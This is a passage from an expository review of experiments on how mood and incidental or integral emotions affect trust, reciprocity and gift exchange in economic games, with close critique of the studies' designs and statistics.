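The setting is closer to ordinary life than a laboratory. Participants could cheer and groan with other fans, and they were watching something they might have chosen to watch anyway. The effects of a harrowing film may come mainly from people who would normally avoid such films. Bhanot and colleagues also warn that participants in a laboratory mood induction may respond as they think the experimenter wants. The purpose of the study is less obvious during a football match, although 15 rounds of questions about happiness and money may have made some people in the bar suspicious.

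The feelings were mild, however. At most three of the 64 participants were watching their favourite team, and participants rated how much they cared about the team they were supporting at an average of 2.8 out of 7. Fans of the local New York teams might have reacted more strongly if one of those teams had been playing.

Alcohol is the most obvious factor the study did not control. Participants bought their own drinks, and the researchers saw nobody become visibly drunk but did not measure how much anyone drank. Steady drinking through the evening cannot easily explain the results, because the same touchdown raised the mood of one group of fans and lowered that of the other. Kessler and colleagues also argue that alcohol takes time to work, so a drink bought to celebrate a score would not affect decisions at the next break. This argument is less convincing when a team leads for a long time,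 as the Eagles did in the first match, because their supporters could have been both happier and drunker by the end.

The repeated questions may have hidden some of the effect. People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent, a risk Bhanot and colleagues raise about designs of this kind. That could be one reason half the investors never changed the amount they sent, so that all the changes came from the other 16.

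Having fifteen decisions from each person only partly makes up for this. There were just two matches, and fans of the same team saw the same events at the same time. If something in the bar affected a whole group of supporters at once, their decisions would not be independent evidence. The standard errors account for similarity between one person's decisions but not for similarity between fans, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

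## Films shown only to the second player: mood and reciprocity in a gift-exchange game

The sports bar experiment could not show whether a good mood makes people generous to someone who has given them nothing. Kirchsteiger, Rigotti and Rustichini could measure this with a related game in which the second player can always do something for the first. Their 2000 paper, *Your Morals Are Your Moods*, describes the experiment in full. The 2006 journal version has a more cautious title, *Your morals might be your moods*, but the same main conclusions.

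### Paying for effort

In a gift-exchange game, the first player pays the second, who then chooses how much effort to make on the first player's behalf. The game resembles a job in which the employer sets the wage and cannot control how hard the employee works. In this version the first player had 15 points and could transfer any whole number of them, t. The second player saw the transfer and chose an effort level, e, from 0.1 to 1. Their earnings were

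first player: (15 − t)e

second player: t − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. The lowest effort was free. Each further step of 0.1 cost 0.2 up to an effort of 0.3, then 0.4 up to an effort of 0.8, and 0.6 after that. An effort of 0.4 therefore cost 0.8, and full effort cost 3.6.

Players earned Dutch guilders, worth about half a US dollar each. Effort involved no actual work. It appeared in the instructions as a "conversion rate" because it set how many guilders the first player got for each point kept.

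Suppose the first player transfers 7 points and the second chooses an effort of 0.4. The first player earns 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 guilders and the second earns 7 − 0.8 = 6.2. A selfish second player would choose an effort of 0.1, keep all 7 guilders and leave the first player with 0.8. As in the Trust Game, a first player who expects this transfers nothing, so the first player earns 1.5 guilders and the second earns nothing.

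The experimenter multiplies the transfer in the Trust Game but not in the gift-exchange game, where the gain comes from the second player's effort. That effort multiplies whatever the first player kept, so a larger transfer leaves less to multiply. Raising effort from 0.1 to 0.4 always costs the second player 0.8 guilders, but it gives the first player 4.5 guilders after a transfer of zero and only 2.4 after a transfer of 7. A second player who cared only about how much the first player gained per guilder spent would make less effort after a larger transfer.

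Second players could also choose an effort above 0.1 after receiving nothing, which left them with a loss. Kirchsteiger and his co-authors used "generosity" for the effort chosen after a zero transfer and "reciprocity" for the rise in effort with the transfer. These correspond to the level and the slope of a trustee's return schedule.

The slope can reflect a dislike of inequality as well as gratitude. A second player who wanted both players to earn the same would choose an effort of about 0.2 after a transfer of 3 and between 0.6 and 0.7 after a transfer of 7. The experiment had no counterpart to Cox's game C to separate this motive from gratitude. A change in the slope could therefore mean that mood affects gratitude, dislike of inequality, or both.

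### A boxing match and a massacre

The 130 players were undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, who took part in ten sessions in 1999 and 2000. Half were first players and half were second players, and they kept these roles throughout. They played five to eight rounds, depending on the size of the session, with a new partner each time, which produced 437 pairs of decisions. Players saw only what their own partner did in each round, so nobody could build a reputation. The experimenters paid them for every round.

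Before the game, the first players left the room and the second players watched about six minutes of film. In five sessions, 34 second players saw the boxing match from Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*, in which Chaplin hides behind the referee to avoid a much larger opponent. In the other five, 31 saw Nazi troops clear the Kraków ghetto in *Schindler's List*. The first players came back without being told which film their partners had seen.

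The second players then rated how happy or unhappy they felt on an 8-point scale. The working paper's printed labels for the scale run in the opposite direction from its reported average scores, so the scores are hard to interpret. A rank test, which checks only whether one group tended to answer higher than the other, shows that the groups clearly differed in mood (p < 0.0001), and Kirchsteiger and colleagues report that the Chaplin group was happier.

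Only second players saw a film, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on how mood affects investors. Drouvelis and Powdthavee (2015), in *Are Happier People Less Judgmental of Other People's Selfish Behaviors?*, cite it as showing that people in a good mood transfer more of their money to the other player, but the first players, who made the transfers, had not watched anything. Their average transfer in the first round was 5.4 points in both the happy and the sad sessions. Over all rounds it was 5.1 in the happy sessions and 5.4 in the sad ones, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). If it was real, it would most likely reflect what first players had learned from their partners.

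### Where the two lines cross

Overall, second players chose the lowest effort 42 per cent of the time, and their average effort was 0.30. Their effort rose with the transfer in both moods, but by different amounts. The table covers transfers from 0 to 9, which account for almost all the decisions.

| Transfer | Decisions, happy / sad | Average effort, happy | Average effort, sad | First player's earnings, happy | First player's earnings, sad |
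|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 / 15 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 2.52 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 22 / 18 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 12 / 7 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 11 / 9 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.74 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 13 / 12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 33 / 21 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 28 / 26 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| 7 | 33 / 49 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 2.40 | 3.26 |
| 8 | 22 / 23 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 2.54 | 3.32 |
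| 9 | 17 / 16 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 2.96 | 2.81 |

To summarise the pattern, Kirchsteiger and his co-authors fitted a regression that allowed each second player to have a higher or lower general level of effort. Leaving out the smaller terms, which adjust for sex and for unusually small or large transfers, it is

effort = 0.0144 + 0.0588t + G × (0.0837 − 0.0219t)

where G is 1 for a second player who saw the happy film and 0 for one who saw the sad film. Sad players raised their effort by 0.0588 for each extra point they received. Happy players started 0.0837 higher but added only 0.0369 per point, a slope more than a third flatter.

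The lines cross where the term in brackets is zero, at t = 0.0837 ÷ 0.0219, or about 3.8 points. The regression predicts more effort from happy players when the transfer is below that point, and more from sad players when it is above. First players usually transferred more than 3.8 points, so on average they earned more with sad partners. A first player who transferred 7 points, the most common choice in both sets of sessions, earned 3.26 guilders from a sad partner and 2.40 from a happy one, a difference of 36 per cent. Over all transfers, the averages were 2.75 and 2.50 guilders, a difference of about 10 per cent.

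Trusting a partner was more profitable in the sad sessions than in the happy ones. First players who transferred 6 points earned more than twice as much as those who transferred nothing in the sad sessions, but only 12 per cent more in the happy sessions. The players do not seem to have noticed this difference, since their post-game ratings of their own performance and their partners' decisions had no significant relationship with the film.

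Kirchsteiger and colleagues concluded that a good mood makes people more generous and a bad mood makes them more reciprocal. They also argued that economic theories of fairness cannot assume that a person's concern for others stays fixed. The evidence for the two mood effects is not equally strong.

### Few acts of generosity, many unreturned favours

The higher level for happy players misses the usual 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.078). It also depends on a straight line fitted to effort choices that could not fall below 0.1, yet the line for sad players starts at about 0.01. Most of the data come from transfers of 4 or more. If one group's line is flatter over that range, it will tend to start higher when extended back to zero, even if nobody was generous to a partner who sent nothing.

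The happy players' higher average effort after a transfer of zero is weak evidence because it comes from only three of their 31 choices, two of 0.7 and one of 1.0. The choice of 1.0 cost that player 3.6 guilders. The other 28 choices were the lowest effort. Sad players chose the lowest effort in 14 of 15 cases, and the two groups show no detectable difference at this transfer (p = 0.68). For all transfers of 2 or less, happy players went above the minimum in 9 of 65 cases and sad players in 3 of 40.

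The difference is much clearer after larger transfers. When first players transferred 6, 7 or 8 points, happy players chose the lowest effort in 30 of 83 cases, and sad players in 12 of 98. The flatter slope is therefore largely due to happy players who accepted a generous transfer and gave the minimum in return. Over the whole experiment, happy players chose the lowest effort 48 per cent of the time and sad players 35 per cent, which does not fit well with a simple claim that happiness makes people generous.

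Seven of the 34 second players who saw the happy film never chose more than the minimum effort of 0.1, compared with two of the 31 who saw the sad film. Chance could produce a difference this large about one time in ten. A player who always chooses 0.1 has a slope of zero, which lowers the group's average slope. If everyone else had responded equally steeply in both moods, the larger number of these players in the happy group would alone account for about two-fifths of the difference in slope. The happy film may have made some people selfish, or the happy sessions may by chance have included more people who would have been selfish anyway.

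In the joint regression, the probability of so large a difference in slope arising by chance is far less than one in a thousand, but this overstates the evidence. Separate regressions for the two groups gave slopes of 0.0358 and 0.0603, with standard errors that imply a probability of about one in fifty. Neither calculation accounts for some people responding more steeply than others whatever their mood, or for all the second players in a session seeing the same film. In the first round, when each second player had made only one choice, the sad group's effort was higher by 0.05, with a p-value of 0.09.

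The result for reciprocity is therefore suggestive and the result for generosity weak. Two other features of the design make both harder to interpret. No group watched a neutral film, so the study can't show whether happiness weakened reciprocity, sadness strengthened it, or both. The sad film also probably aroused emotions other than sadness, as Çıbık's sad clips did, but the Tilburg researchers asked only how happy or unhappy people felt. Players who had just watched soldiers murder families may have been thinking about how people ought to treat one another, which could have made them more careful to repay a fair partner.

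Çıbık's results give only partial support, because the sad trustees' larger returns looked like greater generosity rather than reciprocity. In the sports bar, there was no sign that happiness changed the slope.

It is not obvious why happy people would respond less to what a partner has done, since happy investors in Lount's experiments responded more than neutral ones to a partner's reputation. The two findings are compatible if, as Lount argued, people in a good mood rely on first impressions and pay less attention to details. A reputation gives an immediate impression, but a second player in Tilburg had to judge a transfer on a scale from 0 to 15 and consult a table of costs. Nobody has tested this explanation with the gift-exchange game.

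### Whether happy people mind selfishness less

Happy players might also return less after a generous transfer because they see less wrong in doing so. Drouvelis and Powdthavee studied such judgements by asking 237 University of York students, who had no stake in the outcome, to read about a selfish second player and rate that player's morality from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good). Of these students, 117 read about a trustee who returned nothing after an investor with £20 had sent £0, £5, £10, £15 or £20. The other 120 read about an employee who made the least possible effort after receiving a wage of £5 to £25.

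The students judged a trustee who returned nothing more harshly when the first player had given more. On average, they rated this trustee at +4 after a transfer of £5, −21 after £10 and −38 after £20. They also gave +8 to a trustee who had received nothing. That trustee had no choice to make, so the positive score suggests that some ratings were not moral judgements.

The students then watched either an advertisement in which passengers dance in a railway station or a minute of sea waves, and rated the same cases again. The dancing raised their happiness by 0.8 to 1 point more than the waves did, on a 7-point scale. The table shows how much their average ratings of the selfish trustee changed.

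| Amount the investor sent | Change after the happy film | Change after the waves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | +4.0 | +4.9 | −0.9 |
| £5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| £10 | +3.9 | −0.5 | +4.4 |
| £15 | +3.2 | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| £20 | +2.3 | −0.3 | +2.6 |

After the happy film, students were slightly more lenient towards trustees who had received £10 or more, but not towards the others. If happy players in Tilburg also felt less obliged to repay a generous transfer, they would behave much as they did. In the employer-employee version, however, the extra leniency was greatest at middling wages and disappeared at the highest wage.

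These changes are small on a 100-point scale, and the evidence for them is weaker than Drouvelis and Powdthavee suggest. The researchers tested whether ratings changed within each film group, found significant changes for £10 and £15 after the happy film and none after the waves, and concluded that happiness made the difference. A stronger test would compare the two groups' changes directly, because one change can be significant and the other not, even when the two don't differ significantly from each other. Among students who watched the happy film and judged trustees, those whose happiness rose more also became more lenient, but this link was not statistically significant among those who judged employees.

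The students gave ratings twice within half an hour, with an obviously cheerful film in between, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The cases were also hypothetical, and a student who finds it slightly less bad for a stranger to keep £60 will not necessarily keep the money when it is real.

### Behaviour that outlasted the mood

The second players in Tilburg began the game in very different moods, but when they rated their mood again after the last round, there was no detectable difference between the groups (p = 0.77). Those who had seen the sad film felt much better than before the game. The slight drop in mood among those who had seen the happy film could be due to chance.

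Nobody measured mood between rounds, so it is unclear how long the difference lasted. *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media* found that a mood induced by film weakens quickly in the first two minutes and then returns slowly to normal. It recommends keeping later tasks short or renewing the mood, for instance with music. In Tilburg, the second players filled in a questionnaire and waited for their partners to come back before the first transfer arrived, so some of the effect may have worn off before they made any decision.

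The difference in effort did not fade the way the difference in mood did. Average effort was 0.05 higher in the sad group in the first round, and 0.04 higher over all rounds. If mood caused the gap in effort throughout, that gap should have narrowed more as the moods converged.

Andrade and Ariely offer a possible reason in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*. They argue that people infer their preferences from their earlier choices, without realising that a passing emotion influenced those choices. To test this, they showed students either an episode of the comedy *Friends* or a film scene in which an arrogant boss fires a man, and then had them play an ultimatum game. Each student in the main analysis received an offer of $2.50 out of $10. Of the angry students, 73 per cent rejected it, compared with 40 per cent of the happy ones.

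The students then spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with pictures, after which the two groups no longer differed in anger or happiness. Next they proposed how to divide $10 with a new partner. Those who had been angry asked for $5.80 on average, and those who had been happy asked for $6.50. In a final round, when the partner could not refuse, the averages were $7.00 and $8.00, though this difference was marginally significant (p = 0.08).

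Anger would normally be expected to make people less fair, so the direction of the result suggests that the students were following their earlier decision rather than a leftover feeling. Someone who has just rejected an unfair offer may conclude that fairness matters to them. After Andrade and Ariely controlled for whether each student had accepted the first offer, they detected no further effect of the film on the second game. They did not test students who watched a film but skipped the first game, a comparison that would have shown whether the early decision was necessary.

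The second players in Tilburg each made between five and eight similar choices in a row, so a player's first choice could have influenced several later ones. If it did, the later choices mostly repeat those made while the mood was still fresh, and the 437 decisions provide much less evidence about mood than 437 independent decisions would.

### A pay rise followed by a week's wait

The fading of moods can also be useful to an experimenter. A gift usually pleases the person who receives it, so an employee who works harder after a pay rise might be repaying the employer or might just be in a good mood. Sautua (2023), in *Disentangling the influences of positive reciprocity and mood on gift exchange at work*, separated the two in a field experiment by varying when people started work. Some workers heard that they would get an unexpected pay rise and began at once. Others heard the same news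 and began a week later, by which time the lift in their mood had disappeared. If R is the effect of reciprocity on productivity and M the effect of mood, then

increase among those who start at once = R + M

increase among those who start a week later = R

Productivity rose in both groups, mostly because of reciprocity. Mood also contributed significantly among the workers who began immediately.

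The subtraction assumes that gratitude lasts for a week even though the good mood does not. If gratitude also fades, the method counts the lost gratitude as an effect of mood and overstates M. *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006) reports that people hired to enter data for a university library, or to raise funds door to door, worked considerably harder in the first few hours after a generous raise, but the effect then faded. That pattern could come from a passing mood, fading gratitude, or both. In Sautua's experiment, productivity rose among workers who waited a week, which is good evidence that gratitude lasts longer than the mood.

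The effect of mood may not contradict the Tilburg result, in which happy people did less for a generous partner, because the two kinds of effort are different. A happy worker may type faster or find the job less tiring, without meaning to repay anyone. In Tilburg, effort was a number on a sheet of paper with a fixed cost in money, so a good mood could not make it easier. The workers' mood also came from the employer's gift and may have included warm feelings towards the employer, while Chaplin's boxing match had nothing to do with the partner in the game.

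Gifts at work do not always increase effort, whether or not mood changes. In the three field experiments in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, unexpected gifts did not raise workers' productivity but did make them willing to do extra work. The workers made an effort even when they gained nothing from it, and the amount of effort did not depend on its value to the employer. In *No Gifts Returned*, pairs of workers doing data entry became less productive after one or both received a surprise bonus, especially when both did.

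## Playing against someone known to be angry, guilty or grateful

The first players in Tilburg did not know which film their partners had seen, so they could not adjust their transfers to a partner's mood. Outside the laboratory, people often know what mood someone is in and act on it. An employee who hears that the manager is in a bad mood may wait until the next day to ask for a pay rise. Kausel and Connolly (2014), in *Do people have accurate beliefs about the behavioral consequences of incidental emotions?*, tested whether investors in the Trust Game adjust in this way and whether they are right to.

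### What investors expect from an angry trustee

In their first study, Kausel and Connolly asked people how various incidental emotions would affect another person's trustworthiness in general. In the second and third studies, investors faced trustees who were angry, guilty, grateful or neutral. Investors who knew their trustee's emotional state acted on their beliefs about how that emotion affects people. Some of those beliefs were wrong. Angry trustees, in particular, behaved significantly differently from what people expected.

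Kausel and Connolly warn that knowing a partner's emotion may leave both players worse off. This suggests that investors expected too little of angry trustees, because if they had expected too much, they would have sent too much and the trustees would have gained.

People might expect little from an angry person for several reasons. Motro, Kugler and Connolly (2016) point out in *Back to the basics* that people associate anger with aggression and with breaking rules. An angry person has probably just suffered an offence or an injustice, and may want to retaliate or to avoid being hurt again. But someone who is angry about something unrelated, such as a parking fine, won't necessarily take it out on a stranger in a game. Çıbık's sad films made trustees almost as angry as they were sad, and those trustees returned more than neutral trustees did.

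A trustee's anger can change the amount sent only through what the investor knows or guesses about it. Dunn and Schweitzer instead studied how an investor's own anger affects trust.

### What a mistaken belief costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both players start with $10 and that trustees return $1.20 for each dollar sent, whether or not they are angry. An investor who knows nothing about the trustee's mood sends $6, but one who hears that the trustee is angry expects only 60 cents back per dollar and sends $2.

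| | Investor sends $6 | Investor sends $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount returned | $7.20 | $2.40 |
| Investor finishes with | $11.20 | $10.40 |
| Trustee finishes with | $20.80 | $13.60 |
| Total | $32.00 | $24.00 |

The mistaken belief costs the investor 80 cents and the trustee $7.20. More generally, if trustees actually return q dollars for each dollar sent, every dollar the investor holds back costs the investor q − 1 dollars and the trustee 3 − q dollars. The trustee, who has done nothing wrong, bears most of the loss when q is below 2.

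Sending less because of a false belief about anger loses the investor money only if q, the amount returned per dollar sent, is above 1. In the first 1995 treatment, trustees returned 90 cents per dollar. At that rate, an investor who sent $2 instead of $6 would finish 40 cents better off, while the trustee would lose $8.40. A wrong belief about angry people can therefore leave the investor with more money if it offsets too much confidence in people generally. The belief can also be hard to correct, because an investor who sends nothing never finds out what the trustee would have returned.

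### Anger in one player, knowledge in the other

A trustee's anger may change their return schedule, and it may also change the amount sent if the investor knows about it. The amounts returned are not enough to tell these effects apart. In the example above, the trustee known to be angry returned $2.40 and the other returned $7.20, even though their return schedules were identical. The whole difference came from the amounts investors sent, but someone who saw only the returns might conclude that anger makes people less trustworthy.

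To measure how anger affects trustees, researchers need to compare angry and neutral trustees who received the same amount. They can do this by asking trustees how much they would return for each amount they might receive, or by not telling investors the trustee's mood, as in Tilburg. To measure how knowing the trustee's mood affects investors, they can compare what informed and uninformed investors send to trustees in the same mood.

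Players can often see a partner's face. Tortosa, Strizhko and colleagues (2013) found in *Interpersonal effects of emotion in a multi-round Trust Game* that players trusted partners who looked happy more than those who looked angry, even after repeated experience. An angry trustee who knows that the investor has heard about the anger may read a small transfer as caution rather than meanness.

### Frightened partners in a stag hunt

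Kausel (2017), in *Assessing Others' Risk-Taking Behavior from Their Affective States*, studied how people play against someone known to be afraid or happy, using a coordination game called the stag hunt. In this game, two players choose separately whether to hunt a stag or a rabbit. Either can catch a rabbit alone, but they can catch the stag only together, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only for a player who expects the other to hunt it too.

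Kausel left out the hunting story and offered 98 business students a choice between a safe and a risky option. The earnings reported in the paper are consistent with payoffs of $10 for anyone who chose the safe option, $20 each if both players took the risk, and nothing for a player who took the risk alone. With these payoffs, the risky option earns more on average than the safe one if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too.

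One player in each pair wrote about a happy event, a frightening event or a recent class. The other always wrote about a class and then learned what kind of event the partner had described. Players with a frightened partner, for example, read that the partner had written about being followed at night by men who might be dangerous. Both players then chose at the same time. This design separates the effect of knowing about a partner's emotion, which shows in the informed players' choices, from the effect of having the emotion, which shows in their partners' choices.

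| | Neutral partner | Frightened partner |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 16 | 16 |
| Informed players' estimate that the partner would take the risk | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| Informed players who took the risk | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| Partners who actually took the risk | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Average joint earnings | $26.88 | $18.13 |

Informed players expected fear to make their partners cautious, but 14 of the 16 frightened partners took the risk, compared with 10 of 16 in the neutral group. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.10), so fear may have had no effect on the partners. Even so, the 36 per cent that informed players expected was far too low, since the lowest plausible true rate is about 62 per cent. Hearing that the partner was happy made no detectable difference to what informed players expected or chose.

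The mistake cost both sides money. Informed players estimated a 35.6 per cent chance that a frightened partner would take the risk, which made the risky option worth $7.12 on average, less than the certain $10. The actual rate was 87.5 per cent, so the risky option was worth $17.50, and an informed player who chose safety gave up $7.50 on average. Frightened partners who took the risk could expect only $6.25, because so few informed players joined them. They would have expected $13.75 if informed players had treated them like neutral partners.

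Kausel measured the accuracy of each estimate by its squared error:

score = (f − d)²

where f is the estimated chance that the partner would take the risk, and d is 1 if the partner took it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a player who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. The average was 0.24 with neutral partners, so those players predicted barely better than that. With frightened partners it was 0.38. Knowing about the fear left people with worse predictions than no information would have.

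These results come from small groups. The difference between the 5 and the 11 informed players who took the risk is significant in the test Kausel used (p = 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The loss in joint earnings is also less certain than the paper reports. The paper gives p < 0.01 for the $8.75 gap between pairs with frightened and neutral partners, but p = 0.070 for the larger gap of $13.05 between pairs with frightened and happy partners. The two p-values seem to be swapped. Recalculating the first comparison from the choices and payoffs gives a p-value of about 0.08.

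Kausel also asked for the estimates after players had made their choices, so someone who had just played safe might have justified it by saying that the partner was unlikely to take the risk. Reading about a frightening night could also have made some informed players uneasy, so their caution may not have come only from a belief about the partner.

The result does not apply directly to trustees. Players in a stag hunt decide without knowing what their partner will do, so they have reason to ask whether fear will make the partner cautious. A trustee already knows what the investor did, so an investor who hears that the trustee is frightened has to guess whether fear makes people less generous. That guess may be wrong in a different way from a guess about caution.

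### When both players are angry

Motro and colleagues argue that people act on their beliefs about a partner's anger mainly when they are angry themselves. Since anger involves blaming someone, they expect angry people to pay more attention to others and what they may do. An angry person who learns that the partner is also angry will expect little cooperation and offer little in return. A calm person may hold the same belief about anger but give it less thought.

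Four experiments studied cooperation in a single round. Two measured what people expected and two measured what they did. People expected angry partners to cooperate less. Actual cooperation was lowest when both partners were angry, and the researchers concluded that incidental anger alone is not enough to reduce it. An experiment that made only one player angry could therefore find no effect, which may be relevant to the weak average effects of anger on the amount sent.

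If two angry players each hold back because the other is angry, both will see the uncooperative behaviour they expected, even if anger alone would not have caused it. In the Trust Game, an investor who distrusts an angry trustee might send little, and a trustee who reciprocates would then return little.

The stag hunt results fit less well with the idea that calm people pay less attention to a partner's emotion. The informed players had only written about a class, yet they still seemed to respond strongly to a partner's fear. But their response forms reminded them of what the partner had written, which would have made the emotion hard to ignore. The stag hunt also involved fear, and Motro and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond anger.

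A partner learns more from anger about the game than from anger about something unrelated. In *Intergroup Emotional Exchange*, participants saw a member of their own group break the trust of someone in another group. In one condition, the person whose trust was broken replied, "I am angry about the round". Participants then gave more to another member of that person's group in the next round, apparently because the message made them less proud of what their own side had done. They could tell from the message that someone felt wronged, and why. An investor has no such reason to make amends to a trustee who is angry about a parking fine.

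### Investors who tell trustees how they would feel

An investor might also try to influence the trustee by revealing an emotion. Xiao (2026), in *Emotion revelation and trust*, registered a trial at Erasmus University Rotterdam in which investors can tell trustees how they expect to feel if they are repaid or let down, rather than how they feel already.

In this simplified Trust Game, the investor can either keep $5 and give the trustee $5, or trust the trustee by keeping $2 and sending $8, which becomes $24. The trustee then decides how much of the $24 to return. Trusting is profitable for the investor if the trustee returns more than $3 (one-eighth of the $24). Returning $11 would leave both players with $13.

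All investors first report how happy they would be if the trustee reciprocated and how disappointed if not, choosing between slightly, moderately and very. The design then assigns them at random to one of four conditions, with 100 online participants planned for each:

| Condition | What the trustee learns if the investor trusts |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about the investor's feelings |
| Positive | How happy the investor would be if the trustee reciprocated |
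| Negative | How disappointed the investor would be if the trustee did not |
| Free choice | Either of these, as the investor prefers |

Investors choose how strong their message is, and they need not be honest. Xiao will compare the message with their earlier answer to see how much they exaggerate or play down their feelings. Someone who expects to be slightly disappointed may threaten to be very disappointed, hoping the trustee will feel bad.

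The trial also measures whether the opportunity to send a message changes the return investors expect (b in the formula for the investor's decision) or their attitude to uncertainty (k). After deciding whether to trust, investors choose between bets on what the trustee will return and lotteries with known odds. Xiao varies the odds until an investor finds the bet and the lottery equally attractive.

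Suppose an investor values a bet that the trustee will return at least $8 as much as a 45 per cent chance of the same prize, and values a bet that the trustee will return less than $8 the same way. One of the two bets must win, so an investor who didn't mind unknown odds would value them at 100 per cent in total. The missing 10 points reflect a dislike of ambiguity, whatever the investor believes about the trustee. Xiao uses a fuller version of this method to calculate each investor's dislike of ambiguity, how finely they distinguish between likely and unlikely returns, and how much they expect back.

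With 100 people in each condition, the planned study has a good chance of detecting a difference in the share who trust only if the difference is large, at least around 18 to 20 percentage points. Because trusting is profitable even when the return is low, most investors in the control group may trust anyway, and a message could not then raise the share much further.

Xiao's registration, last updated on 13 April 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and has no results. It gives 31 May as the planned end of the intervention and 31 August as the end of the trial. The listed outcomes cover investors' decisions, expectations and messages, but not what trustees return. Those returns would show whether investors are right about the effect of their messages or as mistaken as Kausel and Connolly's investors were about anger.

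## Emotions caused by the game, and what happens in later rounds

The investors in the Rotterdam trial predict how they will feel if the trustee repays them or lets them down. In *Predictable and predictive emotions*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) asked players how they felt once they knew the outcome, and then surprised them with a second game with the same partner. These feelings were integral emotions, because the players' own decisions and earnings had caused them.

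### Promises, returns and an unexpected second game

The 458 participants, at Chapman University in California, formed 229 pairs. The trustee began by promising to return a whole number of dollars from 0 to 20. Both players knew the promise was not binding. The investor could then keep $5, which left the trustee with nothing, or hand it over, which gave the trustee $20. In that case, the trustee decided how much of the $20 to return. Investors could not send part of the $5, so the study shows whether they trusted the trustee but not how much.

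After the game, both players rated how strongly it had made them feel each of 20 emotions, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). They learned only after this that they would play again in the same roles. Before the second game, the trustee could write the investor a message. The trustee then made a new promise.

| First game | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who promised more than $5 | 218 of 229 | 95.2% |
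| Investors who trusted | 191 of 229 | 83.4% |
| Trusted trustees who returned at least what they had promised | 155 of 191 | 81.2% |
| Trusted trustees who returned more than $5 | 169 of 191 | 88.5% |

Investors took the promises seriously. They trusted 87 per cent of the trustees who promised them a profit, two of the nine who promised only their $5 back, and neither of the two who promised less. The figures imply that at least 14 trustees broke their promise but still gave the investor a profit.

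### What players felt after each outcome

Schniter and Sheremeta fitted a straight line for each emotion, relating its rated strength to the amount the trustee returned. The table shows the predicted ratings for three return amounts and how much of the variation in ratings each line explains.

| Emotion | Nothing returned | $5 returned | $10 returned | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's anger | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 51% |
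| Investor's frustration | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 48% |
| Investor's appreciation | below 1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 35% |
| Trustee's guilt | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 28% |
| Trustee's shame | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Trustee's pride | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7% |

All the emotions changed in the expected direction. Anger followed the outcome much more closely than guilt did, and investors who got nothing back felt more anger than trustees who kept everything felt guilt. The low end of each line is uncertain because only 22 trusted trustees returned $5 or less. A straight line is also only a rough fit, and for appreciation it predicts a rating outside the scale.

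Broken promises had similar effects. The investor's anger was 0.23 points higher, and the trustee's guilt 0.14 points higher, for each dollar the return fell short of the promise.

### Guilt, apologies and renewed trust

Three students who did not know the hypotheses read the trustees' messages and counted as an apology any that acknowledged an offence. The chance of an apology rose both with the size of the broken promise and with guilt. In one of the fitted models,

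log-odds of an apology = −4.13 + 1.28 × guilt + 0.29 × dollars short of the promise

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of an apology divided by the chance of none. For a trustee who returned $5 less than promised, the formula gives a 20 per cent chance of an apology if guilt was at its minimum of 1, and a 76 per cent chance if guilt was 3. Shame also predicted apologies, but not once the model included guilt as well.

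In Schniter and Sheremeta's study, a model with the size of the broken promise and pride explained 29.2 per cent of the variation in apologies, though pride had no significant link with apologies. Adding guilt, shame and feeling believable raised this to 41.8 per cent, an increase of about 13 points. Schniter and Sheremeta attribute the full 41.8 per cent to the four emotions, which overstates the role of emotion because the model also includes the size of the broken promise.

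The evidence on renewed trust is weaker. Eight of the investor's emotions, taken together, predicted whether he or she would trust the same trustee again (p = 0.005), but only frustration had a notable link of its own, and it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Each extra point of frustration cut the odds of trusting again by more than half. Anger had almost no separate link, but it may still matter. Angry investors were usually frustrated and aggravated too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the three feelings in one regression.

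Messages seemed to help restore trust. An investor who received an apology had about 14 times the odds of trusting again as a similar investor who did not, though the plausible range is 1.4 to about 140.

Schniter and Sheremeta argue that investors can rely on such messages because predictable emotions prompt them. If so, guilty trustees should return more in the second game as well as apologise, but the data do not show that. Among the 36 trustees who had broken a promise, no emotion predicted what they did next. Among those who had kept their promise, each extra point of shame was associated with a return about $2.10 lower, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. These results are hard to interpret because the two groups add up to all 191 trustees whom investors trusted in the first game, including any whom the investor did not trust again. Those trustees had nothing to return,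 and the paper does not explain how the analysis treated them.

### Why these links are only correlations

Nobody assigned the players their emotions, so a frustrated investor could also have refused to trust again because of what they had learned about the trustee. Schniter and Sheremeta adjusted for the gap between what the trustee promised and what they returned, but a straight-line adjustment may miss part of what investors learned. Adding that gap and the trustee's new promise to the eight emotions raised the variation explained only from 17.8 to 20.3 per cent. The emotions evidently overlapped heavily with these two measures, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

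Personality is another possible explanation. Someone who worries about treating others badly may feel guiltier than most people and also apologise more readily, even if a momentary rise in guilt would not make anyone apologise. Apologising cannot have caused the guilt, because players rated their feelings before they wrote or read any message. But the researchers did not measure how investors felt after reading an apology, when they made the key decision.

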